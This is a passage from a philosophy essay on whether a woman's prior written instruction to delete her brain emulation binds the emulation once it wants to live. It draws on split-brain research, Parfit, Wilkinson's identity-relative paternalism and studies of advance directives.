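The nearest real example of one person with two wills comes from surgery for severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested patients after this operation. While a patient stared at a dot, the researchers briefly flashed a word or picture to one side of it. If it appeared on the left, it reached the right hemisphere first, and in most people that hemisphere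 can't speak. The patient would say he had seen nothing, yet his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, could find the matching object by touch.

One teenage patient, P.S., could also spell out answers with his left hand. When the researchers asked him aloud what job he wanted, he said he would be a draughtsman. When they put the question to his right hemisphere alone, his left hand picked out the letters for "automobile race". Results like these persuaded many people that the operation leaves two minds in one head.

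Later findings have made that less certain. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported tests on two patients who could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, about equally well in speech and with either hand. But the patients couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. Critics reply that the hemispheres may still exchange some information through deeper parts of the brain, or that one may pick up cues from movements the other starts. The dispute remains open because there are so few patients to test.

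Neither reading helps the original much. If Sperry's patients had two minds, then sharing a body, a name and a past isn't enough to make a single will, and Mara's successors no longer share even a body. If Pinto's patients had one mind, it was probably because their hemispheres still shared a brainstem, a body and a steady flow of signals. The successor in the kitchen and the one in the virtual room have no such connection.

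The original could point out that doctors accept a split-brain patient's spoken consent without asking his right hemisphere to answer with his left hand. But usually nothing suggests that the right hemisphere would disagree. Suppose P.S. had asked a surgeon to remove his healthy right hemisphere because it annoyed him, and his left hand had kept spelling out "no". Hardly any surgeon would operate just because the half that could talk had consented.

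## Deciding what a choice made before the scan can settle

Suppose P.S. had agreed, before the fibres between his hemispheres were cut, that a surgeon could later remove the right one. When his left hand spelled out "no", the right hemisphere would have been going back on a decision that both had once shared. Mara can make a similar decision about her emulation. On 22 February, a week before the scan, she is calm and well informed when she instructs the clinic in writing to delete the emulation after it has run for seven days. When a technician comes to delete it on 8 March, the emulation remembers writing the instruction and feeling that it had made up its mind, but says that it wants to live.

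The original now only has to show that the emulation is the person who signed, not that she and the emulation are the same person. If it is the person who signed, the deletion is its own choice and the technician is only doing what it asked. This argument is better than her earlier ones because it doesn't rest on one successor's power over the other, and it might succeed on some theories that make the identity premise false.

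### Who signed the form

If a person is a living body or a brain, the emulation signed nothing. It seems to remember signing because the clinic copied Mara's memory of doing so. The emulation also signed nothing under the non-branching clause or, while the original is healthy, under Nozick's ordinary rule. On all these views, Mara consented to the death of somebody who didn't exist yet, and nobody can give that consent on another person's behalf.

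The original has a stronger case under stage theory, because the emulation can truly say, "I signed it." Her case is also stronger under multiple occupancy, which holds that two people were there before the scan and both signed. But if neither of them could single herself out in thought before the scan, neither could agree to her own deletion. They could agree only that whichever of them woke up in the computer would be deleted, as two sailors might agree to draw lots to decide who jumps overboard. The one who loses may be wrong to refuse, but it isn't obvious that the other may force her.

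Suppose the emulation did sign. Then it is a competent adult who made a decision about its own life in February and changed its mind by March, and such a person can normally withdraw consent. If the emulation didn't sign, it never agreed. So the original has a problem whichever theory is correct, and she needs a reason to think that this particular agreement is irrevocable.

### Taking back consent

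Medical research has moved steadily away from irrevocable consent. Under the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, a subject could end an experiment if continuing seemed impossible to him. *The evolution of withdrawal*, a paper on biobanks, contrasts this with the view of later commentators that subjects have an unconditional right to withdraw and don't have to give a reason.

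The right causes difficulties when researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* points out that a volunteer who leaves early may endanger other people as well as herself. That might justify isolating her until she recovers, but not killing her. Mara's emulation endangers nobody by staying in its virtual room.

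The original could reply that she relied on the agreement. She would never have let the clinic scan her if she had expected a second Mara to stay for good, so the emulation owes its existence to a bargain that it now wants to break. Her reliance can justify compensation, and perhaps the emulation should pay for its own computer and give up its share of the house. But someone who breaks off an engagement may owe money for the hall and still doesn't have to marry. Owing your existence to a plan doesn't oblige you to do what the plan requires, either. Parents who had a second child so that she could give bone marrow to the first can't take it from her at twenty if she refuses.

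### Binding yourself against a change of mind

Mara may have seen this coming. Suppose that she added a line to the form: "It will beg. Take no notice."

Parfit considers a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. The general later tells them to forget the attack and retreat. Parfit thinks they should retreat, despite the first order. Most of us similarly believe that the person we made a promise to can release us from it, unless something clouds their judgement. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, your friend may ignore your later begging, because addiction has clouded your judgement. Odysseus, tied to the mast while the Sirens sang, is another exception.

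Wanting to live isn't in itself a sign of clouded judgement, or no dying patient could competently ask for treatment. This counts against the reply, which the original might make, that fear of death is the emulation's Siren song. The emulation has had a week to think, and it can pass any test of competence that the original can. Odysseus could also be glad, once the ship had passed the Sirens, that his crew had ignored him, whereas the emulation can't be glad of anything after it is deleted. The original may be pleased with the deletion, but she isn't the one who was overruled.

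One of Parfit's cases seems to help the original more. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit large estates in a few years and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of her husband as his corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

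The technician could compare himself to the young Russian's wife, who also made a promise to somebody who, in a sense, is no longer there. But to use this comparison, the original must claim that a different self has replaced the woman who signed. That is hard to believe after only a fortnight, and it defeats her argument that deletion is the emulation's own choice. Besides, the young Russian only asked his wife to keep some land out of his own hands later in life. If he had asked her to poison the cynical landowner he might become, her promise would not have given her a reason to do it.

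Parfit also notes that you can easily promise to help me and all my later selves, because people often promise to help third parties, such as a friend's children. It is less clear that I can make a promise on behalf of my later selves, since one might object that I can commit only my present self. If that objection is right, the woman who signed could have accepted the clinic's promise to look after the emulation, but she could not have pledged its life.

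### Harming your own later self

Even if Mara could bind the emulation, Parfit gives a reason to doubt that she was entitled to sign the form. In his example, a boy starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. Since Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about a weakly connected later self, he can't always call the boy irrational. But the boy is surely open to criticism. Parfit concludes that the boy's choice is morally wrong, and that nobody should do to a future self what it would be wrong to do to another person.

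He suggests two ways to fit this into a moral theory. We could say it is wrong to increase suffering, whoever suffers. Or we could say that people have special obligations to their own later selves, like those parents have to their children or doctors have to their patients. He compares future selves with future generations. Both "have no vote", because they don't exist when we make the decisions that affect them, so their interests need protection.

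This strengthens the case for paternalism. We don't think we have a general right to stop people from being irrational, but we do think we may stop serious wrongdoing. Parfit therefore denies that autonomy includes a right to impose on oneself "for no good reason, great harm". He adds that this doesn't weaken the usual objections to paternalism, which are that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders can't easily tell what is a mistake.

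If Parfit is right, Mara may have acted wrongly on 22 February even if the emulation is her own later self. But comparing a later self to another person works best when that self is remote, as the smoker's is. The emulation on 8 March is about as closely connected to the Mara who signed as the original is. If closeness were all that mattered, Parfit's claim would give the emulation very little protection.

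The emulation's better protection is that it already exists when the technician arrives, so it can object, and it does. The smoker's later self has no say because he won't exist for another fifty years.

### An advance directive decided by dice

Wilkinson develops Parfit's short remarks into a principle for medicine. One of his cases involves an advance directive, a document in which people refuse treatment ahead of time in case they later can't speak for themselves. In his twenties, John was briefly obsessed with a novel about a man who makes decisions by rolling dice. He began rolling dice himself, and one roll led him to register a refusal of resuscitation. He soon gave up the dice but never looked at the directive again. Now 50 and healthy, he collapses at a party.

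Wilkinson pairs this with a case in which John never wrote a directive. When John collapses, his husband Michael, who has just discovered the same novel, rolls a die and asks the other guests not to call an ambulance. The guests should clearly call one anyway. But in the original case, many people would feel obliged to respect John's directive, even though the reason is equally silly and the harm to John is the same.

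Wilkinson considers two principles that would explain what is wrong with this. *Time-neutral paternalism* would stop people from doing to themselves, at any time, what it would be wrong to do to others. *Identity-relative paternalism*, which he prefers, applies only when the psychological ties that give someone a reason to care about his future have weakened. The moral reason against causing harm is equally strong whether the harm comes tomorrow or in thirty years. But when the harm comes soon, the person's strong interest in his future as he sees it counts against that reason, and Wilkinson thinks we should usually defer to the person. As the ties weaken, so does that interest, and it counts less against the moral reason.

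Wilkinson then narrows the principle in response to a case about two brothers. Abel will probably die without part of Cain's liver, and Cain won't donate. Cain may be behaving badly, but we wouldn't force the surgery on him. Under Wilkinson's final version, therefore, others may stop a person from doing something to a later self only if they would be justified in stopping that person from doing it to someone else. Even if a pregnant woman's refusal of hospital care would harm a very different later self, doctors couldn't force a caesarean on her.

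Wilkinson suggests that advance directives should lose their binding force after a certain period unless the patient formally reviews them. Doctors would still consult an expired directive, but they would treat it like a relative's opinion. He doesn't specify the period, but some official advice encourages patients to review their directives about every two years.

Mara's instruction is two weeks old, so it hasn't expired on any sensible rule. (The answer could be different for a much faster emulation, which could have lived for years by then.) But the guests at the party have to think about John's directive only because he is unconscious. If he woke up and asked for an ambulance, nobody would consult the directive. The emulation is in the position of a John who is awake, so the original would be wrong to conclude that Wilkinson supports her.

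The form would matter more if a fault had left the emulation unable to speak. If the clinic had stored the scan but never run it, Mara's instruction to erase the file should decide what happens to it, because there would be nobody to object.

What somebody wants can change a great deal in a fortnight. Wilkinson discusses Jenny, who plans to give birth at home without medical help despite a serious risk to herself and the baby. If the baby dies, Jenny may see everything differently only days later. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative, and her most vivid example is becoming a vampire overnight. Waking up in a computer as the one due for deletion seems at least as good an example. The emulation keeps nearly all of Mara's memories and tastes, but Mara could hardly have known in February how this would feel.

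### Donors, surrogates and an oboist

One of several objections to Wilkinson's principle is a dilemma that Saunders sets out in *Paternalism, with and without identity*. If the present and future selves are different individuals, we may be justified in interfering, but we are protecting one person from another, which isn't paternalism. If they are the same individual, interfering is paternalism, but we can't justify it by saying that they are distinct. Saunders allows that Wilkinson may avoid the dilemma by drawing on Parfit to deny that identity is all or nothing.

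*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* offers another way out by pointing out that people often act for more than one reason. A mother who stops her son from drinking may be protecting both the young man in front of her and the sick man he will become. Her act can count as paternalistic even if only one of those reasons is. This seems right, but Mara's judge doesn't need it. Stopping the deletion isn't paternalism towards the emulation, who is asking for protection, or towards the original, since nobody is stopping her for her own good.

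Organ donation is a harder case for Wilkinson. Suppose Beth gives a kidney to a stranger, leaving her later self with one kidney and a somewhat higher risk of kidney failure. We would stop Beth from taking a kidney from somebody else, so the principle seems to forbid her generosity. A defender can point out that Wilkinson claims only that the case for intervening is stronger than people recognise, not that we should always intervene. The risk to the later Beth is small, and she may well be proud of the donation. Still, giving up your own kidney can be admirable while taking someone else's never is, which remains awkward for the principle.

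The original might present the deletion as a sacrifice of this kind, saying that in February Mara gave up one of her two futures so that the other could be undisturbed. But Beth has to keep consenting until the anaesthetic takes effect. If she refuses on the way to the operating theatre, the surgeon has to stop, however ill the stranger is.

Another objection is that the paired cases may show only that people who decide for others have duties that people deciding for themselves lack, and nothing about harm to others. Michael is deciding for John, and someone who decides for a patient is supposed to follow the patient's wishes or interests. Michael follows the dice instead, so the guests may overrule him simply for failing in that duty. John had no such duty when he filled in his own form.

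This is a strong objection to Wilkinson's use of the pairs, although Parfit's argument about the smoker doesn't depend on them. It also applies to the original if she claims to be carrying out the emulation's own wishes. A patient needs a surrogate only when she can't decide for herself, and a surrogate who passed on the patient's wishes from last month while she was saying the opposite would do no better than Michael.

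In *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, Schantz argues that the principle contradicts itself. Schantz's example is an oboist with a disease that will quickly destroy her hearing and dexterity and kill her within a year. A drug would let her play for longer but shorten her life by some months. If she takes it, she may come to think that what she loved was sharing music with her family, and regret losing those months with them. If she refuses it, she may find the extra months joyless without music. Either choice could therefore harm a later self with different priorities, so under the principle we should stop her from taking the drug and also stop her from refusing it. Schantz thinks that nearly all important choices have this structure.

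We could reply by comparing how likely and how bad the two harms are. Schantz answers that we would have to be almost omniscient to do this, because nobody can predict how illness will change a person's values. Doctors should keep that in mind, but it doesn't establish a contradiction. Two patients can both have a claim to the last bed on a ward without making medical ethics incoherent. If the reasons on each side of the oboist's choice are about equal, we can let her decide.

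Mara's judge can ask the emulation what it values instead of having to predict it. The possible harms are also unequal, since the emulation loses its life if the technician deletes it, while the original only has to live in a world with someone very like her if he doesn't.

*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* also considers the objection that a person owns all her successive selves and it is up to her to shape their lives, even badly. If this objection worked, it would help the original. The paper replies by asking which self is the owner. Only a self at a particular time makes a decision, and it would be "chronologically unfair", a phrase the paper takes from Rawls, to favour an earlier self's chance to shape a life over a later self's. So the emulation has as good a claim to own itself in March as Mara had to own her later selves in February.

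### If every working week were somebody else

A judge who protects the emulation because later parts of a life are like other people may end up protecting far too much. Mark Johnston points out that theories like Lewis's also imply that there are shorter-lived things made of some of a person's stages, which he calls *personites*. One might begin on Monday morning and end on Friday night. On Wednesday it has the same brain and thoughts as Mara. If mental abilities give someone moral importance, the personite seems to be as important as she is.

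Register (2023), in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, describes a problem this causes. Suppose a reckless driver injures you and owes you compensation. Many of the personites that now share the driver's body began after the accident, so they did nothing wrong, but making the driver pay makes them pay too. Promises, loans and delayed gratification raise the same problem. If Mara studies Spanish from Monday to Friday for a holiday in Spain in June, a personite that ends on Friday does all that studying but no longer exists when she takes the holiday.

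Parfit and Wilkinson aren't committed to personites. They speak of a later self only where psychological ties have weakened, and Parfit treats talk of later selves as a choice about how to describe a life. But anyone who thinks that a part of a life can have claims against the rest needs a way to say which parts do. Otherwise it would be wrong to go to the dentist, because the visit causes pain to some parts of a life that end before the benefit comes.

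Register's solution is that a being matters in the way persons do if it is the object of a pattern of self-concern. When you stub your toe, the pain makes the event bad, and your sense that the toe is part of you directs your concern at a particular being. On Wednesday, Mara's hopes and fears are about the woman who will go to Spain, not the personite that will end on Friday, so the personite has no moral claims of its own.

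This solution distinguishes the emulation from an ordinary week in Mara's life. The emulation dreads 8 March on its own behalf and has plans for June that don't involve the original. It therefore has its own pattern of self-concern, even though the woman who signed the form meant the emulation to last only a week. The judge can protect it without also having to protect the Monday-to-Friday personite.

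### Why a person's own choice has authority

The original may answer that all this misses something simple. Mara decided, and people have a right to decide about their own lives. White asks what makes such decisions valuable and, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, distinguishes three reasons:

- *Instrumental value.* You usually know best what will suit you. If you can read the menu, you will probably order a better dinner for yourself than a stranger would.
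- *Representative value.* A choice can express who you are. You may want to choose your wife's present yourself even if a friend has better taste.
- *Symbolic value.* Letting you choose recognises your standing as a competent adult, and overruling you can be demeaning.

White argues that the instrumental value of a choice that affects the distant future depends on psychological connectedness, because you can judge well what your later self will want only if that self is still enough like you. The representative value also drops if you later reject the values you meant to express. Neither point depends on what personal identity is. Even if we are animals and last as long as our bodies do, a choice someone made earlier may serve her badly if her values have since changed completely. Only the symbolic value requires a theory of identity, because a right to decide for yourself covers the later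 person only if that person is you.

These distinctions weaken Mara's form even if the emulation is the person who signed it. In February, she was guessing what it would be like to be the emulation. The emulation knows, so it can now judge its own interests better than she could. She may also have meant the form to express her belief that one life is enough for anybody, but the emulation has been living a second life for a week and no longer believes that.

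The original can object that White's argument is about large changes of personality, and the emulation has hardly changed. This is fair if we measure connectedness by counting memories and traits. But connectedness matters to instrumental value because it makes a person's guess about her later self more reliable. Mara guessed wrong about the only matter her form covers, and the emulation's thousands of other connections to her don't make that guess right.

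That leaves the symbolic value. If the emulation is Mara, it has the standing of a competent adult today. The technician would show more respect for that standing by listening to the emulation than by citing a form.

White discusses a case from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in which a woman writes an advance directive refusing all life-saving treatment, including antibiotics, if she loses her mental abilities. A stroke then leaves her moderately disabled but happy, and she wants to live. She catches pneumonia, and her doctors judge that she isn't competent to cancel the directive. Buchanan and Brock assume that she is still the same person, but they find it tempting to treat her. White explains that the woman couldn't imagine being happy in this state when she wrote the directive, so her choice has little instrumental value now. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of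 Advance Directives* similarly argues that a directive loses authority as the ties that give people reason to care about their futures weaken. If doctors may hesitate to follow the directive of a patient who can't competently revoke it, they have much more reason to stop when the emulation competently revokes its own.

Some defenders of advance directives prefer a biological theory of identity. As White reports, Sabine Müller and her colleagues adopt one because it guarantees that a patient with severe dementia is the same person who signed the directive. Their approach works badly for the original, because the emulation has never had the signer's body.

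Buchanan and Brock also defend directives in a way that doesn't require identity. People have interests that outlast them, such as an interest in what happens to their families after they die, and we respect these by carrying out their wills. So perhaps the woman who signed had a lasting interest in there being only one Mara. Many people would understand that wish, and it might give the clinic a reason not to start another copy. But Buchanan and Brock allow that we may have to weigh such interests against those of the patient who is alive now, and the signer's wish doesn't entitle her to dispose of a copy who already exists.

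### What people think about old instructions

Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity*, report a study of a similar conflict. Participants read about a patient with late-stage dementia who could no longer make her own decisions. She had once signed a directive refusing treatment in certain circumstances, which had now arisen, but she seemed happy and her illness was easy to cure. The researchers asked whether doctors should follow the directive and whether she was "still her true self".

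Almost all the participants who thought that the patient was still herself said that the doctors should treat her anyway. The original Mara needs the opposite result, since she argues that her earlier instruction binds the emulation because it is still Mara. These participants apparently thought that the patient's still being herself was a reason to attend to how she was now. Earp and colleagues warn that the result needs more work. They don't think that a moral judgement is correct just because it is popular, but they do think that anyone who would give a popular judgement no weight has the burden of proof.

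A study by Kevin Tobia, which Earp and colleagues describe, fits the original's case slightly better. In it, a man joins a research project and then has a terrible accident that changes his moral character. He wants the researchers to destroy the data they have already collected from him. Participants tended to think he had the right to insist on this if the accident had made him a better person, but not if it had made him a worse one.

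Vilius Dranseika and colleagues repeated the study in several countries and included lawyers. The direction of the change also affected the lawyers' answers, but overall they tended to say he was still the same person. They were more willing than lay people to let him withdraw after he changed for the worse.

The lawyers' view is easier to defend. A competent patient who becomes unpleasant can still refuse surgery, and it would be strange if an emulation had to stay likeable to keep its right to refuse. The study was also about destroying data, and someone might lose the right to have a file destroyed but keep the right not to be destroyed. Mara's emulation hasn't had an accident, and it has the character she had in February. If that character entitled her to give consent, it also entitles the emulation to withdraw that consent.

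### When the choice is fatal

The original could try to use another consequence of Wilkinson's theory. If James refuses his vaccine and dies of COVID-19 soon afterwards, the man who dies is psychologically close to the man who refused, so Mill's principle protects the choice. If he survives with brain damage, he will have harmed a later James who is different enough to be like another person. The case for overruling James may therefore be stronger if his choice would leave him injured than if it would kill him. Wilkinson calls this a potential paradox. He accepts that his principle wouldn't support a ban on assisted suicide, even if a doctor thought the patient's future would be worth living, because the distant later self who might have enjoyed that future would never exist to be harmed.

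The original can say that both points apply to her. The woman who signed on 22 February was psychologically close to the emulation that will end on 8 March, and the deletion won't leave a damaged later emulation behind.

But James can change his mind. He can ask for the vaccine at any time before he falls ill, and nobody would refuse him because he had said no before. Wilkinson's leniency lets a person act on what he wants now, whereas the original wants to use it against what the emulation wants now. The original also can't defend the deletion by pointing out that no later emulation will exist to complain. That may show that the deletion doesn't harm a later self, but the same is true of any painless murder, and the victim is the person alive when it happens.

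The same leniency would apply if the emulation still wanted to end on 8 March. Its choice would then be like James's, or like a request for assisted suicide, and the form from February would be some evidence that the wish was settled. The technician would still have to ask. He should do so when the original is out of the room, and make sure the emulation knows it can say no.
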